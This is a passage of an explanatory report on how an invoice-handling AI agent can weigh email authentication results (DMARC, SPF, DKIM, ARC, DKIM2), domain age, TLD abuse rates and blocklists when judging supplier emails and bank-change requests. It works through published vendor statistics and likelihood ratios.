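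The filter and the provider may each write an Authentication-Results header, so whoever sets up the agent also has to decide which one to use. The filter received the original connection, so its SPF result is usually more informative, provided the company has good reason to trust the filter and can stop outsiders from forging its header.

### Lookalike domains and display names

Sometimes every check works correctly, but the reader then mistakes one domain for another. For example, fraud from northfieldpapers.example succeeds only if the reader thinks that domain belongs to Northfield. Attackers also use lookalike domains in links. One email that Microsoft analysed led to online.amphen0l-fci.com, with a zero in place of the letter "o".

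Fraudsters can make 791 near-copies of "northfieldpaper", rather than 375, if they can add or remove a letter as well as change one. That total excludes names with digits or hyphens and longer names such as northfieldpaper-accounts. A list of suspicious names could never be complete. It is much easier to compare the verified domain with the one in the supplier file, character by character, and treat any difference as a different sender. Ordinary code does this perfectly. A language model is unsuitable because it works with fragments of words and can miss a changed letter. Exact comparison also catches letters from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "а" looks just like the Latin "a", but a domain that contains it has a different form in the DNS, beginning with "xn--".

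A mismatch shows only that the domain isn't on file. Northfield may have bought a new domain, and a new supplier won't be on file yet. Either way, the agent has no record to check the domain against, and someone has to confirm the right domain another way before a pass is good evidence of who sent the message.

Faking the display name is a simpler trick. "Identity deception", which includes posing as a colleague, accounted for 19% of Cloudflare's email detections. Cloudflare also counted attempts to steal about $123 million by email in 2025, and the vast majority of that sum involved the use of another person's name. The average request was for about $49,000. These are attempts that Cloudflare caught, so they don't measure losses. A false display name can mislead an agent even if its software gives it the full address. If the agent looks up "Northfield Paper" in the supplier file by name,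 it will find the real supplier's record and may attach the fraudster's email to it. It should look up suppliers by verified domain instead.

A sender can also put more than one address on the "From" line. Herr and Levine warn that DMARC covers only messages with exactly one Author Domain, so an attacker might add a second domain to escape the check while the mail program displays the forged address. Most such messages are abusive or unwanted. An agent's software should set them aside instead of picking one of the addresses.

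### Forwarding and mailing lists

Honest mail fails mainly because it doesn't always travel straight from sender to recipient. Suppose the company has changed its name, and its old address, accounts@oldname.example, forwards everything to invoices@company.example. If Northfield writes to the old address, the company's mail provider receives the email from the oldname.example server, which isn't on Northfield's SPF list, so SPF fails. If the forwarding server puts its own address in the envelope, SPF passes, but for oldname.example, which isn't aligned with the Author Domain.

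Northfield's DKIM signature can still authenticate the email, because it doesn't depend on the route. Herr and Levine write that signatures generally stay valid under simple forwarding, and that domains with a "reject" policy must not rely on SPF alone. But Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, write that many forwarding systems also edit headers, add footers or change the encoding, any of which can invalidate a signature. They add that Northfield can't solve the problem by listing the forwarders in its SPF record, because it can't identify them all.

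Mailing lists cause more trouble because they routinely edit what they pass on. If Northfield posts its prices to a trade association's list, the list's software may put "[Paper-Trade]" in the subject and an unsubscribe link at the bottom. The DKIM signature no longer matches, SPF passes only for the list's domain, and DMARC fails. If a recipient's server rejects the email because of Northfield's DMARC policy, the list's software may treat the address as dead and unsubscribe the recipient.

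List operators have worked around this by changing the "From" line. Some put the list's own address there, and others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The email can then pass DMARC for the list's domain instead of Bob's. An agent that receives it has good evidence that the list sent it, but has to trust the list operator that Bob wrote it.

Here is how Northfield's email would come out on each route, with a replayed copy for comparison:

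| Route | SPF | Northfield's DKIM signature | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | pass, for Northfield | pass | pass |
| Forwarded, same envelope sender | fail | pass | pass |
| Forwarded, new envelope sender | pass, for the forwarder | pass | pass |
| Replayed by a fraudster | pass, for the fraudster | pass | pass |
| Mailing list, "From" unchanged | pass, for the list | fail | fail |
| Mailing list, "From" changed | pass, for the list | fail | pass, for the list |

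The forwarded and replayed emails can produce the same results, so no rule based on those results alone will accept every forwarded invoice and stop every replay. The company could at least tell the agent's software that it owns oldname.example.

Senders also get conflicting advice about SPF. Microsoft recommends a strict record, ending in "-all", as a defence against forged internal mail. Herr and Levine point out that under such a record, some servers reject mail as soon as SPF fails, before they have received the DKIM signature that would have let the message pass DMARC. These rejections don't appear in the sender's DMARC reports, because the server never received the "From" line. Few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, according to Herr and Levine, who doubt their own advice will change this.

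### Senders' own mistakes

SPF allows a receiver at most ten DNS lookups to evaluate a record. Each outside service a company includes adds at least one lookup, and some add several because their records refer to further records. Northfield might go over the limit after adding a newsletter firm, an invoicing service and a help desk over the years. SPF then returns "permerror" for all its mail. DMARCguard's *SPF Flattening and the 10-Lookup Limit* counts 148,655 domains over the limit, or 4.8% of those with SPF. Their owners are not notified. Their mail can still pass DMARC if it has an aligned DKIM signature.

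Companies also hire services that send mail in their name without alignment, as Northfield's invoicing firm might. DMARC reports would reveal the mistake, but in the scan of 99,300 domains that the Internet Society published, 20.7% of those with a DMARC record gave no address for these reports. A company replacing a DKIM key can also break its own mail by withdrawing the old key too soon, because receivers then can't verify messages still in transit. Azad (2026), in *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)*, therefore advises leaving old keys in place for at least two weeks.

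In each of these cases the agent may see a DMARC failure for the right domain, as it would with a forgery. But if invoices from the supplier, Northfield, have failed in the same way for years, always with a valid signature from the same invoicing firm, one more such failure isn't alarming. The pattern still doesn't prove that Northfield sent the invoice, because the firm's other customers may be able to produce it too. The best fix is to phone Northfield and ask it to correct its records.

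### ARC relied on trust in forwarders

The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, was an attempt to help honest mail pass after forwarding had broken its authentication. Each participating forwarder adds three headers: the results of its own SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks on arrival, a new signature on the message, and a signature over the ARC headers so far. If the trade association's list used ARC, the company's server could learn that Northfield's signature had been valid before the list added its footer.

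It could learn this only from the list, though. A fraudster can pose as a forwarder, write a fake Northfield email, record that it arrived with a valid Northfield signature and seal the record. The chain then passes every cryptographic check, although its contents are false. To use ARC safely, a receiver has to know which of the thousands of forwarders are honest. Adams and Levine report that nobody built a reputation system on that scale in ten years. Even the early adopters fell back on lists of forwarders they already trusted. ARC also gave receivers no way to see what a forwarder had changed.

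In a proposal revised on October 21, 2026, Adams and Levine therefore call for declaring ARC "historic", the IETF's label for standards that people should no longer use. Azad, writing for DMARCguard in May, noted that no large mail provider had announced when it would stop using ARC, so agents may still see "arc=pass" in an Authentication-Results header. This result means that the ARC chain is intact. The agent's software should ignore it unless the company has its own reasons to trust the forwarders in the chain.

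### DKIM2 signs at every hop

DKIM2 would let receivers check the original message for themselves. Every server that handles an email adds a numbered signature, which also covers the envelope sender, the envelope recipient and the time. For Northfield's email to the old address, it would work like this:

1. Northfield's server signs the message and records that it is going to accounts@oldname.example.
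2. The oldname.example server adds a second signature, which records that the message is now going to invoices@company.example. If it has added a footer, it also includes a "recipe", a set of instructions for undoing the change.
3. The company's mail provider checks that the newest signature names the address it is delivering to, that each hop starts where the previous one ended, and that no signature is more than 14 days old. It then follows the recipe backwards to recover Northfield's original text and checks the first signature against it.

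A forwarder can't lie about Northfield's signature here, because the receiver verifies it directly. A mailing list could also leave Bob's address on the "From" line, since the receiver could remove the list's changes and confirm that Bob's domain signed the rest.

DKIM2's three editors work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, so large mail providers are clearly interested. But DKIM2 is still a working draft, and the version of November 1, 2026 was the eighth revision since April 20. Azad found no operator signing mail with DKIM2 as of May and expected broad use in 2027 at the earliest. A company that sets up an invoice agent today has to use the older checks.

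If mail providers do adopt it, it would affect the failures described above as follows:

| Failure | Effect of DKIM2 |
|---|---|
| SPF record too broad | Removed only if receivers stop accepting SPF alone |
| Replay | Harder and easier to trace, but still possible |
| Forged mail through a gateway | Easier to detect, but the server must still act on the result |
| Lookalike domains and display names | None |
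| Forwarding and mailing lists | Largely removed, if every server on the route takes part |
| Senders' mistakes | Fewer from SPF, but senders can still misconfigure their signatures |

DKIM2 would catch an attacker who simply resends a copy of a message to a new recipient, because the recipient in the signature wouldn't match. Azad writes that messages sent on to a new recipient would therefore fail without any reputation system, but this doesn't cover an attacker who forwards the message properly. In the April 2025 case, Google had sent the alert to an account the attacker controlled. Under DKIM2, the attacker could act as an ordinary forwarder, add a valid second signature and produce a complete chain. The receiver would see the attacker's domain in the chain but would still have to judge that domain's reputation.

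Clayton and colleagues expect large providers to detect replays by counting copies of the same original that arrive through third parties. They acknowledge that counting doesn't help a system that has information about only one copy. It would therefore not help a company's mail provider detect a fraudster who replays a single invoice to that company alone.

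## How much should a pass or a failure change the agent's estimate?

Since some forged mail passes DMARC and some honest mail fails, a pass or a failure can only shift the odds that an email is malicious. How far it shifts them depends on how often malicious mail passes and how often honest mail does. An agent can estimate both rates from figures that security companies publish, though the figures come from different sets of emails.

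### A first estimate

Darktrace (2026) detected 32 million phishing emails in 2025, and 70% of them passed DMARC. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that 5.6% of the emails Cloudflare analysed that year were malicious. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on data from Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics site, puts the share of all scanned mail that passes DMARC at 88.99% for the first quarter of 2026 and 89.26% for the third. Cloudflare's own figure for February 2024 was 86.5% (Belson, *Launching email security insights on Cloudflare Radar*).

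Suppose 10,000 emails arrive and malicious mail in general passes as often as Darktrace's phishing does. Then 560 are malicious, and 70% of those, or 392, pass. If 89% of all mail passes, that makes 8,900 emails, so 8,508 of the passing emails are honest. The rest follows by subtraction:

| DMARC result | Malicious | Honest | Total | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 392 | 8,508 | 8,900 | 4.4% |
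| Anything else | 168 | 932 | 1,100 | 15.3% |
| All mail | 560 | 9,440 | 10,000 | 5.6% |

A pass lowers the chance that an email is malicious from 5.6% to 4.4%, a change too small to be much use. Any other result raises it to about 15%, but an agent that treated all of those emails as attacks would raise 932 false alarms and 168 correct ones.

In the same table, a pass appears on 70% of malicious mail and 90.1% of honest mail, so its likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.901, or 0.78. The ratio for any other result is 0.30 / 0.099, or about 3.

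An agent can apply these ratios to a different base rate by multiplying the odds. In the invented example of requests to change a supplier's bank account, a quarter were frauds, so the odds of fraud were 1 to 3. A pass multiplies those odds by 0.78, which lowers the chance of fraud from 25% to 21%. Any other result triples the odds, which raises the chance to 50%. This assumes that invoice fraud passes DMARC as often as phishing in general. It may well pass more often, because some of it comes from suppliers' real accounts.

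After applying a likelihood ratio for DMARC, an agent's software shouldn't also multiply by ratios for SPF and DKIM. DMARC is computed from those two checks, so that would count the same facts twice.

### A failure and a missing record

The 1,100 emails that didn't pass include both emails that failed DMARC outright and emails from domains with no DMARC policy. In Radar's data for the first quarter of 2026, these groups made up 4.33% and 6.68% of mail, respectively. Darktrace's 70% figure doesn't show how the other 30% of its phishing emails divide between the two groups.

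If the malicious mail divides between outright failures and missing policies in the same proportions as all mail, the 15% applies to both results. At the other extreme, if all 168 malicious emails failed outright, they would make up 39% of about 433 outright failures, and the likelihood ratio of a failure would be about 11. The true figure for an outright failure is probably between 15% and 39%, because forging somebody else's domain produces outright failures. A missing policy should then raise the agent's suspicion less than the 15% suggests.

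### Two companies' customers

Darktrace and Cloudflare each count mail sent to their own customers, and classify an email as malicious only if their own filter recognises it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* describes Darktrace's 32 million as "high-confidence" detections. Filters presumably miss some phishing, and the phishing they miss may be more likely to pass authentication. If the 8,900 emails that passed included another 100 malicious ones, the chance that an email that passed is malicious would be 5.5% instead of 4.4%.

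Other filters may also have removed some mail before Darktrace saw it. In an earlier announcement, Darktrace said that 56% of certain threats it caught had already got through its customers' other email security. If those other products block much of the mail that fails DMARC, the phishing that reaches Darktrace will pass DMARC unusually often. The 70% may therefore be too high for all the phishing that criminals send. It could still be about right for an agent, which also reads only the mail that a filter has let through.

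The share of phishing emails that pass DMARC also varies. BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks* reported Darktrace's figure for the first half of 2024, when Darktrace detected 17.8 million phishing emails. An older, higher figure from Cloudflare shouldn't be used in this calculation. Dzuba and Cash (2023), in *Introducing Cloudflare's 2023 phishing threats report*, wrote that 89% of unwanted messages passed "SPF, DKIM, and/or DMARC", which includes messages that passed only SPF, perhaps for an unrelated domain.

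The base rate is the least stable number of the three. According to TechnologyChecker, malicious mail made up 5.37% of what Cloudflare scanned in the third quarter of 2025 and 10.71% a year later. Some of that increase may be due to better detection, since Belson thinks an improved classification system probably explains a jump that began in October 2025. Cloudflare also revises its figures for recent months. It later lowered the malicious share for June 2026 from 18.99% to 9.73%, so anyone who did this calculation in July would have used a base rate about twice the revised one.

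### Cloudflare's 46%

Cloudflare's annual threat report (2026) seems to contradict Radar. In the report, 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC, roughly ten times Radar's failure rate. If 46% of all mail failed, at most 54% would pass, and Darktrace's phishing would pass more often than honest mail. A pass would then raise the chance that an email is malicious from 5.6% to 7.3%.

The threat report describes the 450 million as emails that Cloudflare screened, and Cloudflare's post announcing the report (2026) calls them "analyzed emails". Neither explains how Cloudflare chose them. They can't be all the mail it handled, because Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) draws on billions of messages, and Dzuba and Cash reported a total of about 13 billion for the year to May 2023.

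The threat report's other numbers suggest an answer. Beside the 46% is a chart of threat types, with the following shares for the top three. Belson's review gives the share of malicious messages in which Cloudflare found each type during 2025:

| Threat type | Threat report | Belson, share of malicious messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive links | 25% | 52% |
| Identity deception | 19% | 38% |
| Brand impersonation | 16% | 32% |

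The left-hand column seems to show each type's share of all the warning signs Cloudflare found in malicious mail. It can't show shares of all mail, because a quarter of all email would then contain a deceptive link, and only 5.6% is malicious. The ten types in the chart add up to about 100%, and each number is about half of the one beside it, as one would expect if Cloudflare had counted about two signs per malicious message. Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023) used this method, putting identity deception at 14.2% "of total threat indicators".

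So the 450 million are most likely emails that Cloudflare had already flagged. The size also fits, since 5.6% of 8 billion is about 450 million. This is an inference, and the flagged mail may include some ordinary spam. If it is right, the 46% is a second estimate of how often bad mail fails, alongside Darktrace's 30%, and doesn't conflict with Radar's failure rate for all mail. The whole calculation can then use one company's data.

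The next table repeats the calculation with these alternatives. The second and third rows change only how often malicious mail passes. The last two rows keep Darktrace's 70% and take both the malicious share and the pass rate from the same quarter of Radar's data.

| Figures used | Malicious before the check | After a pass | After any other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 5.6% | 4.4% | 15% |
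| 62% of malicious mail passes | 5.6% | 3.9% | 19% |
| 54% of malicious mail passes | 5.6% | 3.4% | 23% |
| Radar, third quarter of 2025 | 5.4% | 4.3% | 13% |
| Radar, third quarter of 2026 | 10.7% | 8.4% | 30% |

A pass is weak evidence in every row. Its likelihood ratio ranges from 0.59 to 0.79, so it cuts the odds of malice by at most about two fifths. Any other result has a ratio of 2.6 to 5.2.

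In every row, most mail that doesn't pass is honest, but this is less certain for mail that fails outright. If all the phishing that didn't pass in the third quarter of 2026 had failed outright, 59% of failing mail would be malicious. An agent still couldn't safely discard failing mail, because at least 41% of it would be honest.

### Recognising a known supplier

In these calculations, every sender is a stranger, who can easily get a pass for their own domain. An email that claims to come from northfieldpaper.example is different because most forgers can't get such an email to pass.

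Suppose 1,000 emails arrive with northfieldpaper.example on the "From" line, and 200 of them are forgeries. Suppose 95% of the authorized emails pass, while the rest fail because of forwarding and similar accidents, and 1% of the forgeries pass. (These rates are invented.) Then 760 authorized emails and two forgeries pass, so only 0.3% of the passing emails are forged. Among the 238 that fail, 198 are forged, or 83%. An authorized email is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 times as likely to pass as a forged one, which is the likelihood ratio of a pass. The check almost settles whether Northfield's domain authorized the message, although it barely changed the estimate for a stranger.

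The 1% may be too low. If Northfield's SPF record is too broad, a forger may pass every time, which would lower the ratio to about 1. The company can check a supplier's SPF record before relying on its passes.

Authorized mail can also be fraudulent. Darktrace's *Out of character* describes phishing emails from organisations that were familiar to the recipients or at least looked professional. All passed authentication checks, in some cases including DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated them as unlikely to be spam. A likelihood ratio of 95 for authorization does not help the agent detect a thief using the bookkeeper's account.

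### Finding the right record

The main use of a pass is therefore to let the agent's software look up the right record. Suppose the 40 requests to change a bank account, 10 of them fraudulent, divide as follows. "On file" means the domain on the "From" line matches the one in the supplier file for the company named on the invoice.

| DMARC result and domain | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
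|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, on file | 2 | 27 | 7% |
| Pass, not on file | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Fail, on file | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The two frauds in the top row came from suppliers' real accounts, which thieves had broken into. The six below them came from lookalike domains and webmail addresses, and the two at the bottom were forgeries. Two honest suppliers had moved to new domains, and one honest email had failed because it was forwarded.

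An agent that checked only DMARC would group together the 37 requests that passed, eight of them fraudulent. A pass would lower the chance of fraud from 25% to 22%, close to what the likelihood ratio from the phishing figures predicted. Comparing the domain with the supplier file as well would split those 37 into a group with a 7% chance of fraud and a group with a 75% chance. Comparing the domain without checking DMARC would be worse than doing both, because the agent would group the two forgeries with the suppliers' real mail.

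For Northfield's email, the software takes northfieldpaper.example from the mail provider's result, finds the supplier with that domain and opens its record. The record contains the order that matches the invoice, the bank account the company has paid into for six years, and a phone number. The agent can see that the account in the email is new, and can send the finance manager both account numbers and the phone number on file. A 7% chance of fraud is still far too high for an $18,400 payment, so somebody has to phone Northfield. But because the email passed, the agent had good reason to open Northfield's record and didn't have to rely on contact details in the email.

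For an email from the lookalike northfieldpapers.example, the lookup would find nothing, and the agent should handle the sender as a stranger.

### A supplier's own history

Radar's 89% is a share of messages, so a few very large senders with well-run mail systems account for much of it. It is a poor estimate of how often a small paper supplier passes. In the third quarter of 2026, only about 5% of messages came from domains with no DMARC policy, but two in five of the 99,300 domains in the scan reported by the Internet Society had none. Some of the company's suppliers will probably never produce a pass or a failure, and that isn't a sign of fraud.

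The company can get a better estimate from its own mail. Suppose Northfield has sent 72 monthly invoices and all of them passed. Its genuine mail could still fail, so a common correction for small samples adds one to the number of failures and two to the total. This gives an estimated failure rate of 1/74, or 1.4%. If 99% of forgeries fail, the likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.99 / 0.014, or about 73. A second supplier whose invoices failed 18 times out of 72 has an estimated failure rate of 19/74, or 26%, and a ratio of about 4.

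So a DMARC failure would be alarming from Northfield but fairly ordinary from the second supplier. These estimates depend on whether the past invoices were genuine, which the company can confirm from its payment records, and whether the supplier still sends its mail the same way. If Northfield switches to a new invoicing service, its first few invoices may fail despite six years of passes.

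## Do domain age, top-level domain and blocklists predict abuse?

When a stranger's email passes DMARC, the agent's software has no supplier record for the domain, but it can look up what others know about it. Public records show the domain's registration date. Researchers count abuse under each top-level domain (TLD), the last part of a name, such as .com or .help. Security organisations keep blocklists of domains they consider dangerous. These signals also work for web pages, where DMARC doesn't apply. Each is a form of reputation, a prediction about a name based on past behaviour linked to it or to similar names.

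### Looking up a domain's age

The organisation that runs a TLD, called its registry, records the date of every registration. Software can request the date through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), the successor to an older service called WHOIS. WHOIS returned loosely formatted text, while RDAP has a fixed format that programs can read reliably. For the lookalike domain with the extra "s", the answer might include this:

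```
"ldhName": "northfieldpapers.example",
"events": [
  {"eventAction": "registration", "eventDate": "2026-11-28T09:14:02Z"},
  {"eventAction": "expiration",   "eventDate": "2027-11-28T09:14:02Z"} ]
```

If the fraudster's email arrived on December 5, the domain would be seven days old. The fraudster can't backdate the entry, because the registry writes it. An old date is less informative, since criminals can buy or hijack old domains.

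A domain's creation date is not always available. ICANN, which oversees generic TLDs such as .com and .shop, requires registries and registrars (the companies that sell domains to the public) to provide basic registration data through RDAP. This requirement doesn't cover country-code TLDs such as .uk and .cn, and their data is often partial or missing, according to Interisle (2026), a consulting group that studies domain abuse. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) found no usable creation date for about a tenth of 1.52 million malicious domains. When the creation date is missing, Interisle uses the date a sensor first recorded a DNS lookup for the domain. If the agent's software has neither date, it should treat the domain's age as unknown.

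### Why new domains are riskier

Spamhaus, which compiles some of the most widely used blocklists, explains in its *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) that when a criminal buys a domain and uses it immediately, security systems have had almost no chance to see it before. Registrars can't suspend it in advance either. Once the domain is blocklisted, the criminal abandons it and buys another, sometimes for as little as $0.49. Interisle cites an ICANN-sponsored study in which each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations.

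Interisle also measured how many new domains turn out to be malicious. People registered 84,961,989 domains under generic TLDs in 2025, and by May 18, 2026, at least one of Interisle's blocklists had included 8,496,811 of them, or 10%. Interisle thinks the true share may be 20%. It expects late listings to bring the total to about 10.1 million, then adds two unlisted domains for every three listed ones, a ratio from ICANN researchers who searched for names registered in the same batches. The 20% estimate therefore assumes that a domain bought alongside malicious ones is malicious too, which is plausible for a name like 22253.pink in a long run of numbered names.

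The risk is concentrated in a domain's first days. Mashood and Nabeel collected domains that at least five scanners flagged on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners. The domains first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. Mashood and Nabeel excluded those that criminals had probably hacked and calculated how old the rest were when first detected. The last column below divides each share by the number of days it covers.

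| Age at first detection | Share of domains | Share per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 days | 29.9% | 4.3% |
| Day 8 to day 60 | about 20% | 0.4% |
| Day 61 to day 403 | about 40% | 0.1% |
| Older | about 10% | |

Registrations usually last at least a year. If new ones arrive at a steady rate, there are about as many three-day-old domains as 300-day-old ones at any moment, so the last column is a rough guide to relative risk. On any given day, a scanner is about 11 times as likely to flag a domain for the first time if the domain is in its first week as if it is between one week and two months old.

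The study makes malicious domains look somewhat younger than they are, because it classified every domain at least three years old as hacked and excluded it. Including those 159,000 older domains lowers the share that scanners found in the first week from 30% to about 26%.

### Most phishing doesn't come from new domains

Darktrace reports that more than 1.6 million of the 32 million phishing emails it detected in 2025 relied on newly created domains. That is about 5%, so a rule against new domains would have missed about 95% of the phishing. Darktrace doesn't define "newly created", and a looser definition would give a higher share.

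This 5% differs from the VirusTotal figures mostly because Mashood and Nabeel counted domains, while Darktrace counted emails. A criminal might use a thousand new domains that each send a few hundred messages, while a single old webmail domain carries millions. Other filters may also block mail from some new domains before Darktrace sees it, but the same is true of an agent's mail, so Darktrace's figure is probably the better guide to what an agent will receive.

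A new domain can still be a strong warning. Suppose 5% of malicious emails and 0.1% of legitimate ones come from new domains (the 0.1% is invented). The likelihood ratio is then 50. If 5.6% of all mail is malicious, as in Cloudflare's 2025 data, an email from a new domain has a 75% chance of being malicious. For an email from an older domain, the chance is 5.3%, only slightly below the initial 5.6%. The agent's software can therefore treat a new domain as a reason for caution, but it should give almost no weight to an older one.

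### What a 30-day rule costs honest newcomers

If the software had distrusted every domain younger than 30 days, the rule would have applied for a month to each of the 85 million domains registered in 2025. It catches a malicious domain only if the criminal uses it in that month. In the VirusTotal data, scanners had found 30% of the malicious domains after a week and 50% after 60 days, so 40% is a reasonable guess for 30 days.

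| | Interisle's count | Interisle's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious domains | 8.5 million | 16.8 million |
| Other domains | 76.5 million | 68.2 million |
| Malicious domains caught, at 40% | 3.4 million | 6.7 million |
| Other domains per malicious one caught | 22 | 10 |

The rule would cover 10 to 22 other domains for each malicious one it caught. This ratio is an upper limit on the harm to honest new businesses, because many of the other domains belong to investors or to firms protecting a brand, or stand unused for months, and the rule does not affect a domain that contacts nobody. Criminals may also use a domain for some days before a scanner notices, in which case the rule catches more than 40%. If only one in ten of the other domains sent mail or published a page in its first month (another invented number), the ratio would fall to between one and two honest domains per malicious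 one.

Even that is a poor reason to discard mail. Under such a rule, a bakery that opened three weeks ago would get no reply from half the companies it wrote to. The agent does much less harm if it asks a person to look at the email instead.

Spamhaus uses a much shorter window. It lists domains that were registered, or that it first observed, in the past 24 hours, on the grounds that honest owners rarely use a domain so soon. This leaves most new domain owners unaffected, but in the VirusTotal data, scanners detected only 7.4% of malicious domains within a day of registration.

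Domain age can also fail in the cases where the invoice agent needs help. In the invented example of 40 requests to change a bank account, eight passed DMARC from a domain that wasn't on file, and six of those were frauds. Suppose four of the frauds came from lookalike domains registered that month and two from old webmail domains, while both honest suppliers had just moved to brand-new domains. Then four of the six requests from new domains (67%) would be frauds, as would both requests from old domains. A new domain would be slightly reassuring, because the honest suppliers are in this group only because they changed domains.

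### A TLD's abuse rate and its share of all abuse

Belson found that 99.8% of the email Cloudflare analysed from .christmas domains in 2025 was spam or malicious, as was 99.6% of the email from .lol. More than 90% of the email from .cfd and .sbs was malicious. These abuse rates measure the bad share of each TLD's email, not each TLD's share of all bad email. Belson ranked every TLD that averaged at least 30 messages an hour, so a TLD could lead the ranking with about 260,000 messages a year. Voci, a Cloudflare director, wrote in the slide deck *Cyber Threat Landscape* that .christmas "originated the largest share of malicious and spam email", which could be misread to mean that .christmas sent more bad email than .com.

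Interisle gives the number of new domains and the number of malicious ones for each generic TLD. The last column shows each TLD's share of the 8.1 million malicious registrations that Interisle had counted by the end of April 2026.

| TLD | New domains, 2025 | Malicious | Abuse rate | Share of all abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 39,469,949 | 1,927,917 | 4.9% | 24% |
| .top | 5,193,483 | 1,793,822 | 35% | 22% |
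| .xyz | 7,236,034 | 275,896 | 3.8% | 3% |
| .locker | 22,201 | 16,192 | 73% | 0.2% |

A TLD's abuse rate matters to an agent judging an email from a .locker domain, while its share of all abuse matters to someone deciding whether a TLD rule is worth having. If a company had blocked the 20 generic TLDs with the highest rates in Interisle's ranking, about 60% of the new domains it blocked would have been malicious, a much higher proportion than with the age rule. But the block would have covered only 5% of all malicious registrations. Blocking .com would cover nearly a quarter of them, but it would also block most of the company's suppliers.

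The rate itself also depends on what one counts:

| Measure | .cfd | .sbs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of emails, 2025 (Belson) | over 90% | over 90% |
| Malicious share of domains registered in 2025 (Interisle) | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Share of all domains listed, October 2025 to March 2026 (Spamhaus) | 17.5% | 3.0% |

The gap is even wider for .lol, where nearly all the email was bad but only 6.2% of the domains registered in 2025 were on Interisle's blocklists. Probably few honest owners of .lol domains send email from them, so a small number of bad domains accounts for almost all the mail. The email rate is relevant when an agent judges a message, but it would be badly misleading for a .lol web page.

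### Attackers change TLDs

Abuse statistics describe the past, and attackers can move to another TLD for the price of a new domain. Microsoft (2026) tracked the domains behind Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out fake sign-in pages designed to defeat multifactor authentication. At the end of 2025, many of these domains ended in .sa.com, .ru or .es. Over January and February, they shifted toward newer TLDs, including .digital, .business, .contractors, .ceo and .company. Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the service in early March, and from the last week of that month, more than 41% of its domains were under .ru.

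A company that blocked .ru in December would have caught fewer of these domains in February. If it had then dropped the rule, it would have missed two in five at the end of March. Blocking .digital as well would have helped little, since at most about 7% of the domains used it in any month. Software that reads only the last part of a domain name would also treat .sa.com names as ordinary .com names.

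Listings for whole TLDs change almost as fast. Spamhaus listed 93,940 .cfd domains in the six months to March 2026, up from 24,760 in the previous six, while its listings for .pro fell by 79%. Part of the .cfd rise may come from better data on phishing by text message, so a large change in listings doesn't necessarily mean an equal change in abuse. If an agent's software uses TLD abuse rates, it should refresh them at least monthly.

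### How a blocklist works

A blocklist lets software check one particular domain instead of the group it belongs to. Many lists answer through the DNS. The software puts the domain in front of the list's own name and looks up the result:

```
northfieldpapers.example.dbl.blocklist.example   A   127.0.1.4
```

A DNS blocklist reports a listed domain by returning a code in the form of an IP address. In one common scheme, 127.0.1.4 means that the domain is used for phishing. If the domain isn't listed, the DNS replies that no such name exists. Some lists also return codes for errors, such as too many queries, so software that treats every code as a listing may block every domain it checks.

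According to Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation*, a domain's reputation score depends on who owns it, when and where they registered it, which registry runs its TLD, when and how people have used it, and what infrastructure it is associated with. Spamhaus' techniques include machine learning, simple rules and manual investigation, and it also evaluates authentication and encryption. It adds a domain to the relevant list if the score passes a threshold, and rescores domains as new traffic appears.

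Age and TLD are therefore already part of the score. If an agent's software multiplied the odds once for a listing, again for a young domain and again for a bad TLD, it would count much of the same evidence several times. The same would happen if it multiplied the odds separately for DMARC, SPF and DKIM.

A blocklist operator can also see patterns that an agent with a single email cannot, such as bulk registration. Interisle estimates that 88% of the malicious domains registered in 2025 were registered in bulk, meaning at least ten malicious domains from one registrar with no more than ten minutes between one registration and the next. The largest set contained 10,848 .bond domains, registered in just over five hours.

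### What blocklists miss

Interisle ran a rare test of how complete blocklists are, using a list of bad domains compiled elsewhere. In May 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had found on the infrastructure of Funnull, a company the US government had sanctioned for supporting investment scams. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitored, even after the FBI had published the names. Blocklists may usually catch more, since Funnull spread its registrations across registrars and TLDs.

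Smaller campaigns can avoid blocklists even more successfully. Somebody registered 442 .pink domains, each made up of "teleg" and four random letters, to phish users of the messaging service Telegram. Interisle's sources had listed 77 of them, so an agent that checked one at random would have found no listing about five times out of six.

The choice of blocklist also matters, because the lists overlap only partly. Interisle's eight sources listed 14.9 million different domains in 2025. The largest, from Spamhaus, contained 9.8 million, so a company that used it alone would have missed about a third of the total.

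The delay before listing is harder to measure. Half the malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's study were more than 60 days old when VirusTotal's scanners first detected them, but nobody knows how long criminals had been using them for attacks. Some criminals deliberately leave a domain idle for months so that it no longer looks new. Interisle found that 2.32 million of the domains added to blocklists between June and December 2025 had been registered in 2024, at least five months earlier. Neither study measured the delay that matters for an agent, which is the time between a domain's first malicious message and its listing.

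Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) counts 3.37 million newly listed malicious or suspicious domains between April and September 2026, 57% more than in the previous six months. September had 1.15 million, the highest monthly total on record. The agent's software should therefore check a domain again just before the agent acts on an email, rather than rely on a clean result from the week before.

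### Honest domains on blocklists

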